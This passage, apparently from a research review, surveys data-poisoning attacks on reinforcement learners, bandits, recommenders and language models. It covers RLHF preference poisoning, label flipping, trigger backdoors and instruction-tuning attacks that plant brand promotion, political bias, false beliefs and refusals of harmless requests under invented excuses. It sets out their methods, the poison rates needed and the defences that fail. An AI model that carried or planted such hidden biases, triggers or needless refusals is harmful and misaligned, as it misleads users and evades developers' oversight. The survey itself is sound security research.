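They found that an attacker who changes rewards can always succeed, as in the earlier study, but one who changes dynamics sometimes can't. For example, changing the dynamics has no effect if every action in every state gives the same reward, because the agent then has no reason to prefer one state over another. In a test with four states in a row, where the target policy was always to go right, reward attacks worked at every margin up to 1, while dynamics attacks became impossible above 0.85. In a longer paper, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), the attacker can change both rewards and dynamics.

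Rakhsha and colleagues also attacked an agent that was still learning, by feeding it rewards or next states from a doctored version of the environment. The doctored version that needs the smallest changes in a one-time attack was a poor choice here. It usually changes the target policy's rewards too, so the attacker has to keep intervening for as long as the agent follows that policy. The better attack only makes the alternatives to the target policy worse. This requires larger changes, but the attacker makes them only when the agent departs from the target policy. In simulations, the attacker's average change per step fell towards zero.

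Both studies assume that the attacker knows the environment. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, a 2026 paper, lists later attacks in which the attacker instead learns about the environment by interacting with it, as well as attacks on several agents at once.

### Steering a learner during training

Research on multi-armed bandits, the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, had already shown the advantage of making the alternatives worse. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among a few options, called arms, and learns only the reward of the arm it chose. Websites use these algorithms to pick news articles and advertisements. A good one tries every arm occasionally but soon settles on the best, so the number of times it chooses a worse arm grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T.

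*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees each choice and reward and can change the reward before the algorithm receives it, but doesn't know the arms' true averages. The attacker leaves the target arm's rewards unchanged. When the algorithm picks another arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's running average below the target's by a safety margin.

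The algorithm now treats the target as the best arm and rarely tries the others, so the attacker rarely has to act. For an algorithm that explores at random with a probability proportional to 1/t in round t, the total change grows roughly as

(Σ Δᵢ) · log T + σK · √(log T)

where Δᵢ is the lead of arm i over the target, K is the number of arms and σ measures the noise in the rewards. In a simulation with two arms, this algorithm chose the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in only 6 rounds without it.

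Raising the target's rewards would require a far larger total change, because the attacker would have to alter the reward in nearly every round. With products A and B, adding 0.25 to B's reward each time would total about 2,500 over 10,000 rounds. Subtracting 0.25 from A's reward the six times the algorithm tries A would total 1.5, plus whatever the safety margin adds.

Jun and colleagues attacked two specific algorithms. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) extended the result to every "no-regret" algorithm, meaning any whose average shortfall against the best fixed arm shrinks to zero.

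All this assumes an attacker who can change genuine feedback in any round and by any amount. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, consider that unrealistic. For example, a dishonest restaurant owner can't change the ratings diners give, but can open fake accounts to add more. Their attacker can only add fake records, each with a valid rating, but can add them for any arm, including ones the algorithm didn't choose.

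The attacker waits until a rival arm has been tried a certain number of times, which grows with log T, and then adds enough of the lowest possible ratings to pull the arm's average below a cautious estimate of the target's. UCB, a common algorithm, gives arms with few records a bonus so that it will try them again. The fake ratings count as records, so they also shrink the rival's bonus. Zeng and colleagues proved that UCB then probably won't return to the arm for a time that grows exponentially with the arm's number of records. Their attack works only if the lowest valid rating is well below the target's true average, since otherwise no number of fake ratings could pull the rival's average low enough.

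An attacker who can only add records needs more poisoned records than one who can change existing ones. In the example with 2,000 recorded clicks, an attacker could put B ahead by 0.05 by adding 264 zeros for A and 264 ones for B, which would make up 21% of the resulting data. With a tenth as many genuine records, the attacker would need only about a tenth as many fake ones, so it is easier to attack early.

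### Targets that resist

Ma and colleagues could make the agent learn any policy in their basic setting because it kept a separate estimate for each action in each state. Larger systems often estimate rewards from features of the actions, so the estimates can't all be set independently. For example, if a restaurant's algorithm assumes that customer satisfaction changes linearly with portion size, either the small or the large portion will come out best, or all sizes will tie, so no set of poisoned ratings can make medium the single best choice.

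*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turned this into an exact test for environments whose rewards and dynamics are linear in known features. The test searches for altered reward parameters, within a size limit, that put the target policy's action ahead of the alternatives by a margin ε in every state the policy visits, while leaving the target's own rewards unchanged. If the largest possible ε is positive, an attacker can steer any no-regret learner with an amount of tampering that becomes negligible per round. If it is zero or negative, the total tampering needed for a successful attack grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even against a standard algorithm with no defences.

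They also applied the test to deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network chooses the actions. To do this, they first learned an approximate linear description of each environment. The test correctly predicted which of these descriptions were easy to attack, but its predictions aren't guaranteed to hold for the original environments. Attacks on deep learners can also give only partial control. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one that induced the attacker's chosen action in 75% of the target states.

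### Fake profiles in recommender systems

Many recommender systems rely on collaborative filtering, which uses the ratings or purchases of people with similar tastes to predict what a person will like. In a promotion attack, also known as shilling, someone creates fake user profiles to make a chosen item rank higher in other people's recommendations.

In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) added 25, 50 or 100 fake profiles to a dataset of 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of the website MovieLens. The fake profiles gave top marks to 22 target films. In the more effective design, each profile rated every other film close to that film's average rating, so that it resembled many real users.

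One of the two algorithms tested compared users with one another. Before the attack, each user's top 40 contained an average of 0.57 target films. With 100 fake profiles, the average rose by 1,918%, to about 11.5. The other algorithm compared films instead of users and was much less affected. Its lists averaged less than one target film even after the strongest promotion attack.

The first algorithm's average prediction error rose by only 0.019 on the five-point scale, but the profiles were conspicuous, and Lam and Riedl weren't trying to hide them. The profiles made up 1.3% of users but supplied about a quarter of all ratings, because each one rated every film.

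Later attacks use far fewer fake profiles. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that fake profiles had typically needed to make up more than 1% of a platform's users, and it tests attacks with 0.1% and 0.05%. The attack first finds an item that is easier to promote to the intended audience than the target item, then creates fake profiles that contain both. The system learns that the two go together and starts to recommend the target to people who seem likely to want the other item. The attacker doesn't know the platform's algorithm, so they design the profiles using a substitute model trained on part of the data.

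On a set of Amazon book reviews, ten fake profiles got the target book into the top 20 for 1.14% of the intended audience, and five profiles did so for 0.38%. An older attack with ten profiles achieved nothing. These percentages fit an audience of 1,050 people, which would mean that the book reached 12 of them with ten profiles and 4 with five. On MovieLens data, a single fake profile seemed to raise the rate from 5.82% to 6.20%, but the rate without any poisoning differed by almost half a percentage point between two sets of runs, so this gain may be due to chance.

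Mao and colleagues warn that their results don't show what would happen on a large commercial platform, which also has registration checks and bot detection. Newer promotion attacks target recommenders built on language models. In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026), the attacker has a few fake accounts and a limited number of queries, and can't see the platform's instructions to the model.

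### Defences against poisoned rewards and profiles

Researchers have designed bandit algorithms that tolerate some corrupted rewards. The first appeared in 2018, at the same time as the attack by Jun and colleagues. They point out that this algorithm assumes an attacker who must prepare changes for all the arms before the algorithm chooses one, whereas their own attacker acts after the choice. Zeng and colleagues make the same criticism of later robust algorithms.

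*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) defends agents against an attacker who corrupts a fraction of the rewards to make the agents perform badly. It explicitly excludes attackers who want to force a particular policy.

Another option is to look for signs of tampering. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) introduces a detection mechanism that easily catches the earlier attacks on standard bandit algorithms, but the paper also studies attacks that are harder to spot.

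*Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2023) looks for signs of false ratings in recommender systems by tracking shifts in the list of numbers that represents each item. The method doesn't need labelled examples of fake profiles.

Mao and colleagues tried two detectors on their own attack. They report the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fake profile as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A published detector scored at most 0.22. They read this as a failure, although a score that far below 0.5 means reversing the ranking would have worked fairly well. A simple check for unusual pairs of items scored 0.72. When only 30% of the fake profiles contained both items, the score fell to 0.61, but the attack also lost almost half its effect.

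Such small attacks would be hard to catch even with a much better detector. The book experiment had ten fake profiles among about 11,000 real ones, so a detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 110 real users and at most ten fake ones.

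## Poisoned preference comparisons in the training of language models

A chatbot's rewards come from a reward model, which learns from preference pairs. An attacker can change these rewards by adding pairs to the reward model's training data or by flipping the labels of existing pairs. Both attacks are realistic because many of the people who compare answers are anonymous online workers, and many developers save money by reusing public datasets.

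### How comparisons become rewards

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the scores of two answers, A and B, into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r is the reward that the model assigns to an answer to a given request. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 for A raises it to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices as likely as possible, by minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

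−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers and 60 of them prefer A. The loss is lowest when A's score is higher than B's by log(60/40), or about 0.41. An attacker who wants B to score higher can flip 11 labels, which makes the count 49 to 51, or add 21 comparisons that B wins. Flipping takes about half as many pairs because each flip removes a vote from A and gives it to B.

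People seldom compare the same two answers twice, so a reward model has to learn which features of an answer tend to win. Suppose a dataset of 44,000 pairs includes 40 in which the answers are equally good but only one mentions a certain brand, and people prefer the answer with the mention in 20 of them. The model learns no bonus for mentioning the brand. If an attacker adds 100 pairs in which the answer with the mention wins, it now has 120 wins and 20 losses. The model learns a bonus of log(120/20), or 1.8, and predicts that people will prefer the answer with the mention 86% of the time.

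The poison share in this example is only 0.23%, but the poisoned pairs have to outweigh just the 40 clean pairs that bear on the brand. With 4,000 such pairs, evenly split, the same 100 additions would have raised the prediction from 50% to only 51%. An attacker should therefore find it much easier to plant a preference that few clean pairs bear on than to reverse one that thousands support.

### How training amplifies a bonus

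When developers train a language model against a reward model, the usual objective is

maximise: average reward − β · (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved. Without this penalty, the model tends to start producing nonsense that scores well.

Best-of-N training is a simpler way to pursue high rewards. The language model writes N replies to each request, the reward model scores them, and the developer trains the language model on the highest-scoring reply to each. The developer can then repeat the process with the new model.

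Suppose 2% of a model's replies mention a brand, and the poisoned reward favors those replies when all else is equal. If the model writes 32 replies, the chance that none mentions the brand is 0.98³², or about 52%. In the other 48% of cases, a reply that mentions the brand scores highest. Training on the highest-scoring replies could therefore raise the mention rate from 2% to about 48% in one round, and a second round would bring it close to 100%.

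Real rewards also depend on other qualities, so the growth is usually slower. Growth also depends on how often the model already mentions the brand. If only one reply in 1,000 does, the first round raises the rate to just 3%, and if the model never mentions the brand, the bonus has no effect.

### Planting opinions about brands and institutions

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tested this kind of attack on a complete training process. Their six targets were Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell. They tried to make a language model mention each one favourably and, in separate runs, unfavourably, without using a trigger.

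The attackers poisoned two public datasets. HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, contains conversations with an assistant, and the part they used has about 44,000 pairs. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) has about 349,000 pairs taken from questions and answers on Reddit, where users' votes determine which answer counts as better. The attackers added 2,000 poisoned pairs to the first dataset (4.6% of the original data) and 3,500 to the second (1%).

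Another language model wrote the poisoned replies by editing the originally preferred ones to mention the entity in the intended tone. The attack combined three kinds of pair. The first ranked the poisoned reply above the reply that people had originally rejected. The second ranked the poisoned reply above a reply that mentioned the entity in the wrong tone. The third ranked the originally rejected reply above the one with the wrong tone.

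The pairs involving the wrong tone were essential for controlling opinion. When Baumgärtner and colleagues left them out when poisoning HH-RLHF, the reward model still scored replies with the entity above the originally preferred ones 99.6% of the time, which might be enough for an attacker who only wants publicity. But it also scored mentions in the wrong tone above those preferred replies more than 99% of the time.

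With all three kinds of pair, the reward model's ordinary accuracy on HH-RLHF was 71.8%, the same as without poison, but its preference for poisoned replies over the originally preferred ones rose from 22.2% to 87.8%. On the Reddit data, accuracy went from 72.6% to 72.7%, and the preference for poisoned replies rose from 64.7% to 89.8%. The increase on Reddit is less impressive because the clean reward model already favoured most of the poisoned replies.

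The poisoned preference extended to entities similar to the target. When the researchers replaced each entity with a similar one, the average preference on HH-RLHF fell only from 87.8% to 63.8%. The reward model trained to favour Coca-Cola still scored replies that praised Pepsi higher than the originally preferred ones 86.4% of the time.

The language model then went through three rounds of best-of-32 training. The table shows how often its top-ranked reply mentioned the entity in the intended tone, averaged over the six entities.

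| Dataset and intended tone | Before selection | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, favourable | 10% | 57% | 95% | 100% |
| HH-RLHF, unfavourable | 1% | 5% | 16% | 33% |
| Reddit, favourable | 19% | 64% | 70% | 71% |
| Reddit, unfavourable | 6% | 11% | 12% | 13% |

Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the rate kept rising and reached at least 10%, and 18 of the 24 attacks met this standard. Planting a negative opinion was much harder than planting a positive one. Results also varied widely between entities, which the averages do not show. On the Reddit data, favourable mentions of four entities ended above 93%, but favourable mentions of Coca-Cola reached only 6%, even though the reward model preferred them 94% of the time.

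The most successful attacks would be easy to notice in use, because the model mentioned the entity in nearly every reply, relevant or not. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that an attacker could try to make the model mention the entity only in response to certain requests, but they didn't test this.

### Separate data for the two models

Developers often use the preferred replies from a preference dataset for supervised fine-tuning. In these experiments, this gave the attacker a second way to influence the language model, because the poisoned replies taught it to mention the entity before any selection began. The poisoned replies made up 2.3% of the fine-tuning data on HH-RLHF and 5.1% on the Reddit data.

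To test the effect of poisoning only the language model, Baumgärtner and colleagues re-ranked the poisoned model's replies with a clean reward model. After supervised fine-tuning and after one round of selection, the clean reward model picked few of the replies that mentioned the entity. It picked them often only once most of the available replies contained a mention. They therefore recommend using different sources of data for the two models, or at least a trusted source for the reward model.

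The evidence for this defence is indirect, because it comes only from re-ranking replies from a process that had used poisoned rewards throughout, without retraining the language model on the clean model's choices. The result still fits the explanation that amplification needs both a supply of mentions and a reward that favours them.

### Flipping labels

A dishonest annotator can usually only choose between answers, not write them. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who flips a limited number of preference labels to promote or demote a particular outcome. For example, a company might want to demote a competitor's product, or someone might want a chatbot to stop giving out information about vaccines.

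One attack uses gradients to estimate how each label affects the target, much like the attacks on simpler models described earlier. Another flips labels on the pairs whose contents most resemble the target. The second, cruder attack often worked as well as the first and sometimes better, and it was the only one the researchers could run on a language model.

That test used a dataset of about 30,000 pairs of answers compared by harmfulness. The promotion attack targeted the answer that the clean reward model had scored lowest. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, roughly 90 pairs, gave a success rate of 100%, meaning the target outscored all the answers used for comparison. Demoting the highest-scoring answer worked equally well.

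Several things limit how far this result generalises. Wu and colleagues ran the language-model experiment only once because of its cost, and they attribute its success partly to the dataset, which contains many identical answers. On Amazon product reviews, the attack succeeded 60–70% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned and reached 100% only at 5%. On two of three simulated robots, it succeeded only slightly more than half the time, even at 10%.

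The attack also affected the language model trained on the rewards. Before poisoning, it gave a randomly chosen target answer less than 1% of the time. It gave that answer 93% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped, and 99% of the time with 5% flipped.

An attacker might need only a few accomplices. Wu and colleagues took their data from a larger dataset of about 330,000 question-answer pairs. They point out that 70 annotators had produced that larger dataset, so four dishonest annotators could poison nearly 6% of it.

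*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that targets a general habit rather than a particular answer. It aims to make a language model with 7 billion parameters write longer replies, which cost more when a provider charges by length. The attack finds pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and a clean reward model gives both answers similar safety scores, then flips the labels of those with the greatest difference in length.

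When 5% of the labels were carefully selected and flipped, the model's replies were longer than the clean model's on 73.1% of test prompts. Flipping the same number of labels at random, among pairs where the shorter answer had won, reduced that figure to 57.1%. Careful selection increased the average reply from 63 tokens to 86. The reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer barely changed, from 69.9% to 69.0%, but the share of harmful replies rose from 7.4% to 9.9%. With random flipping, that share rose to 13.7%. When only 1% of the labels were flipped, careful selection had no advantage over random flipping.

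The same method made the model use exclamation marks in 76.3% of its replies, compared with 1.7% without poisoning. Clean comparisons presumably contain little information about punctuation, so a preference like this should be easy to plant.

The later paper *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) treats finding the fewest flips an attack needs as a convex optimisation problem. It shows how to take a poisoned dataset from any existing attack and find another that leads to the same rewards with fewer flips. An attacker who runs the training service doesn't need to keep the number of flips low. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a tampered platform that finds the pairs about a chosen topic in a customer's data and flips some or all of them before training.

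### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves. It starts from a mathematical fact about the objective above: the best possible model multiplies the starting probability of each reply by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). One can therefore turn the equation round and read a reward off the model's own probabilities. If π is the model in training and π₀ the starting model, the implied reward of a reply y is β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)), apart from a constant that cancels out. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

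−log σ(β · [log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))])

This removes a step for an attacker. A poisoned pair acts on the language model directly, and the poisoned reply can be one the model would never have written itself. But the attacker loses the repeated selection that drove mention rates to nearly 100% in *Best-of-Venom*.

The size of β matters too. If a reply's reward leads by 0.2, the best possible model multiplies that reply's odds against the alternative by about 1.5 when β is 0.5, and by about 7.4 when β is 0.1. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) found that models were easier to poison with a lower β, since they could move further from the starting model.

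One attack flipped labels in a dataset of 42,537 preference pairs to make three 7-billion-parameter models give harmful answers. The backdoor version also added a trigger to the poisoned prompts. To choose which pairs to flip, the attackers first trained a clean model and picked the pairs whose two answers it separated most strongly, because flipping these contradicts what the target model would otherwise learn.

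With this selection, poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, or about 212, was enough to have a noticeable effect. After one of the models was trained for five passes through the data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of its replies at 3.42 out of 5. Random flipping required poisoning 4% of the pairs to reach 3.43.

Pathmanathan and colleagues contrast their 0.5% with the roughly 4% that an earlier study needed with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Random flipping under DPO also took about 4%, so DPO isn't eight times as fragile in general. The lower figure comes from choosing which pairs to flip, which works well under DPO but hadn't helped in the earlier study. Choosing them also requires close knowledge of the model, since the most useful pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models.

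Without a trigger, the attack needed far more poisoned data. Even with selected pairs, the attacker had to poison 25% of the data to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. *Best-of-Venom* needed only 1–5%, also without a trigger. The most likely reason for the difference is that the clean pairs in this dataset are all about avoiding harm and so directly counteract the attack, whereas few clean pairs have anything to do with Pfizer or Shell. A trigger helps for the same reason, because no clean pair contains it.

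### How much models differ

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the same attacks on 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO. In one set of tests, they poisoned 3% of the pairs in HH-RLHF so that replies would mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration whenever the question ended with a short, ordinary sentence. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often five of the models mentioned each entity than a clean model did.

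| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 4.3 | 95.9 | 94.9 | 72.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 3.4 | 47.0 | 22.5 | 0.8 |
| Yi-1.5-9b | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7b | 3.8 | 1.7 | 77.7 | 40.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14b | 77.4 | 83.7 | 72.1 | 79.9 |

Without the trigger, most models mentioned the entity at a rate within two percentage points of a clean model's. Larger models weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 series, average attack success rose from 8 points for the smallest model to 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model, then fell to 54 for the largest. In the Yi-1.5 series, the larger model was slightly more resistant.

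A model with a low score in the table may still be vulnerable to a different trigger. The attack raised Llama-3-8b's mentions of Tesla by only 5.6 points when the trigger was the ordinary sentence, but by 96.6 points when it was an out-of-place code word.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poison share between 0.01% and 5%, and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly linearly with the share. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially, but their equations suggest otherwise. For Qwen-1.5-14b and Tesla, each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the mention rate by about 4.7, so 0.1% poison multiplies it by only about 1.2. The equation also can't hold over the whole range, since it predicts a mention rate above 100% at 5% poison.

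None of four other training objectives stopped a related attack that made replies less helpful or more harmful, although one lowered the attack's average effect from 30 points to 23.

### Recent results

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs in HH-RLHF so that models would express a negative view of AI when the subject came up. After DPO, the attack had only limited success. The models had learned to rank the poisoned replies above the rejected ones, but this preference only partly carried over to the replies they generated.

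The DPO loss can explain this, because it depends only on how much one reply gains in probability relative to the other. Suppose the starting model gives the poisoned reply a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the rejected reply 1 in 100. If training lowers these to 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000, the poisoned reply goes from a tenth as likely as the rejected reply to five times as likely. The loss therefore falls, even though the model now gives the poisoned reply half as often as before.

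So the older finding that a few per cent of poisoned pairs can change a model's ranking of answers still holds, but the model's own answers may not change as much. None of these experiments shows how the largest commercial models would respond.

Theorists have returned to the strict version of the problem, in which the attacker wants the model to learn an exact target policy. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) derived bounds on how many artificial preference pairs an attacker must add, both for training with a reward model and for DPO. Their analysis assumes linear rewards or a log-linear policy, and they say it isn't clear whether such attacks are feasible for models in general.

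Flipping labels is harder to analyse than adding pairs, since the attacker can only use comparisons that already exist. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* found that in DPO with log-linear policies, flipping a label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the model's current parameters. The attacker can therefore calculate the effect of each flip in advance and look for a combination that adds up to the desired shift.

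In its survey of this research, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) reports that an attacker who adds pairs may need many of them, while one who chooses which labels to flip can succeed with a small subset. The first result is compatible with *Best-of-Venom* because the attackers there needed only a broad target behaviour and would have accepted any model that showed it.

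Clean-label poisoning can also be done with preference pairs. *DPOison-VL* (2026) describes an attack on models that take both images and text, in which the attacker makes imperceptible changes to the images and leaves the correct preferences in place.

### Votes from users and labels from other models

Some companies also train their models on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes that chatbot users give. An ordinary user can choose the prompt and the vote, but the model writes the reply. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that being unable to write the reply limits an attacker less than it seems to. Their simulated attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a true statement and sometimes a false one, and votes for the false one.

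Most of the experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model called Zephyr and a method that learns from single votes instead of pairs. Of the 2,000 votes in the training data, 200 were poisoned. On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the model chose the false statement 5% of the time before the attack and up to 65% afterwards. Its score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same.

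In another test, the attacker planted false financial news. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 honest ones, the model still picked the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. Hillel and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned votes and much less on their share. If so, a single user could influence a model even on a large platform, where developers might expect honest votes to outweigh that user's. But real platforms may collect far more than 10,000 votes, and this result comes from multiple-choice questions.

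Open-ended questions gave much weaker results. The model didn't repeat the false statements in its own words when trained on up to 5,000 votes, even with as many as 40% of them poisoned. It took 5,000 poisoned votes out of 10,000 to make it do so in 16% of replies. DPO was also harder to attack. With 10% of pairs poisoned, the rates were 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. These results are much weaker than the main ones, though Hillel and colleagues call them comparable.

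Computer code was the exception. After the standard 200 poisoned votes for an insecure way of writing a certain command, the model wrote it that way in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. The researchers suggest that strengthening something the model already tends to do is easier than overriding what it has learned. If so, although they didn't test this, product recommendations should be closer to the code than to the invented animal, since the attack only has to make the model favour one of several phone brands it has already learned about.

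Developers can also have another language model compare the answers. Fu and colleagues note that people who buy or reuse such data usually can't trace how it was made. Baumgärtner and colleagues excluded feedback from models from their experiments, so their results don't show how much of a labelling model's bias would reach the model trained on its choices. Four dishonest annotators out of 70 could taint about 6% of a dataset, but a single biased labelling model could taint more because it might judge every pair.

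## Poisoned examples in instruction tuning

In instruction tuning, an attacker can write the answer that the model learns to give, whereas poisoning preference pairs can only make one answer rank above another. Shu and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* that this stage needs very little data. Some developers have gotten good results from about 10,000 conversations, so a few hundred poisoned ones would be a sizeable share.

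### How a few answers become a habit

For a request x and an example answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimises

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer after seeing the request and the tokens before it. Lowering this loss makes the example answer more likely. It also affects answers to other requests, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

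Suppose 100 poisoned answers deal with different questions about a company, and all of them criticise it. Each example pulls the model's parameters towards criticism and also in a direction specific to that example. Say the shared pull has a strength of 1, while the individual pulls have a strength of 3 and point in random directions. Over 100 examples, the shared pulls add up to 100, while the individual pulls largely cancel and come to about 30 (3 × √100). The model mostly learns to criticise the company, including in answers to questions that no example covered. Real training is more complicated, but the arithmetic suggests that an attacker should vary everything except the target behaviour.

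Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, found that poisoned examples do more damage when they come from a wider variety of tasks. They used 756 poisoned examples to make a model give useless answers whenever a certain name appeared in the input. When the examples came from only two tasks, inserting the name lowered the model's score on unfamiliar tasks by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points for a clean model. When the same number of examples came from 36 tasks, the score fell by 43 to 46 points. In the main experiment, the poisoned model's answers to inputs containing the name averaged two characters. Without the name, it scored 47.4, slightly better than the clean model's 46.2.

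### A name that makes everything positive

The same researchers ran the James Bond experiment mentioned earlier, in which they tried to make a model classify any text containing the name as positive. They trained it on ten classification tasks with about 500 examples each, and 100 poisoned examples made up roughly 2% of the training data. They then tested it on negative texts that mentioned Bond, from 13 tasks it hadn't trained on.

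When the poisoned examples were wrongly labelled, a model with 3 billion parameters classified 92.8% of these texts as positive. With correctly labelled examples, it classified 55.6% as positive, rising to 77.6% when there were 400 examples. Accuracy on ordinary inputs didn't change. The attack worked even with a phrase that insulted an actor.

Filtering helped somewhat because the poisoned examples tended to have a high loss. Discarding the 6.3% of training examples with the highest loss removed half of the poison. A model retrained on the rest misclassified 35.2% of the test texts, and its ordinary accuracy was 3% lower. But the filter depended on a model that had trained for only two passes through the data. After six passes, the model had learned the poisoned examples too, and removing half of them would have required discarding 53.2% of the data. Wan and colleagues also reduced the attack's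 success to 21.4% by stopping training after two passes instead of ten, which lowered accuracy by 4.5%.

### Advertisements and refusals

The AutoPoison attack by Shu and colleagues targets free-form answers rather than text classification. The attacker has a second language model answer ordinary requests while following an extra instruction, such as to mention a brand. The training example includes the request and the answer but leaves out the extra instruction. The poisoned answers are fluent and respond to the request, so they look much like clean ones.

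The researchers poisoned between 1% and 10% of a dataset of 52,000 examples and trained models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. The models mentioned the chosen brand, McDonald's, more often as the share of poisoned examples rose, and the larger models were more susceptible. When asked for Sweden's most famous companies, one model listed McDonald's first. The poisoning worked better with an invented brand than with the real one.

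Another version of the attack taught models to refuse harmless requests with a plausible excuse. One poisoned model wouldn't name the largest US state, on the grounds that it couldn't browse the internet.

Shu and colleagues found no significant loss of general ability, but their tests could hardly have detected one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, both the clean model and the poisoned ones scored about 25.4%, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. On another benchmark, GPT-4 gave the clean model's answers 2.03 out of 10 and those of the model trained to refuse 2.14.

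The paper leaves filtering for future work, but GPT-4 graded a sample of answers written in the same way as the poison. Clean answers averaged 8.07, answers with the brand name 7.95 and refusals 4.36, so a filter based on quality would probably catch many of the refusals and miss the answers with the brand name.

### A hidden instruction for one topic

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, restricted the behaviour to a topic. In virtual prompt injection, the attacker picks a topic and an instruction p and wants the model to behave as follows:

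answer to x = the answer a clean model would give to x and p together, if x is about the topic; the ordinary answer to x, otherwise

Users never type the instruction p. As in AutoPoison, the attacker includes p in the prompt when another model writes the answers, then removes it from the training examples, but here every poisoned request is about the topic. The model being trained can learn p only from the answers.

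The researchers replaced 520 of the 52,002 examples used to train Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, with poisoned ones. The table shows how often the trained model exhibited each target behaviour on test questions about the topic. The last column shows how many poisoned examples survived a filter, calculated from the poison shares the researchers report.

| Target behaviour | Clean model | Poisoned model | Poisoned examples left after filtering |
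|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about Joe Biden | 0% | 44.5% | about 14 |
| Negative about OpenAI | 6% | 72% | about 3 |
| Negative about abortion | 10% | 32% | about 64 |
| Positive about Joe Biden | 82.5% | 93% | about 106 |
| Positive about OpenAI | 82% | 97% | about 12 |
| Positive about abortion | 35.5% | 73% | about 83 |
| Extra line in Python code | 0% | 39.6% | about 6 |

Much smaller amounts of poison were enough to make the model's answers about Biden more negative. With 52 poisoned examples, or 0.1% of the data, 40% of the answers were negative, and with 26 examples, 26% were. AutoPoison, which spreads its examples over random requests, reached only 10.5% with the same hidden instruction and 520 examples.

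This is probably because, as with preference pairs, the poison only has to outweigh the clean examples relevant to the target. Only seven instructions in Alpaca's data mentioned Biden. Yan and colleagues also tested adding clean examples about Biden while keeping the poison at 0.5% of the data. Negative answers fell from 44.5% to 29% with half as many clean examples as poisoned ones, to 21.5% with equal numbers, and to 13% with twice as many clean examples. The rate stayed roughly proportional to the poison's share of the examples about Biden. A developer could therefore dilute an attack by adding balanced examples, but would have to do so for every topic an attacker might choose.

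Poisoning barely changed general quality. On a varied set of requests, GPT-4 graded the clean model 5.1 out of 10 and the poisoned models between 5.0 and 5.2. On questions about Biden, however, the grade fell from 7.3 to 5.3 in the negative attack. The researchers read the answers themselves and found the bias hard to identify without looking things up.

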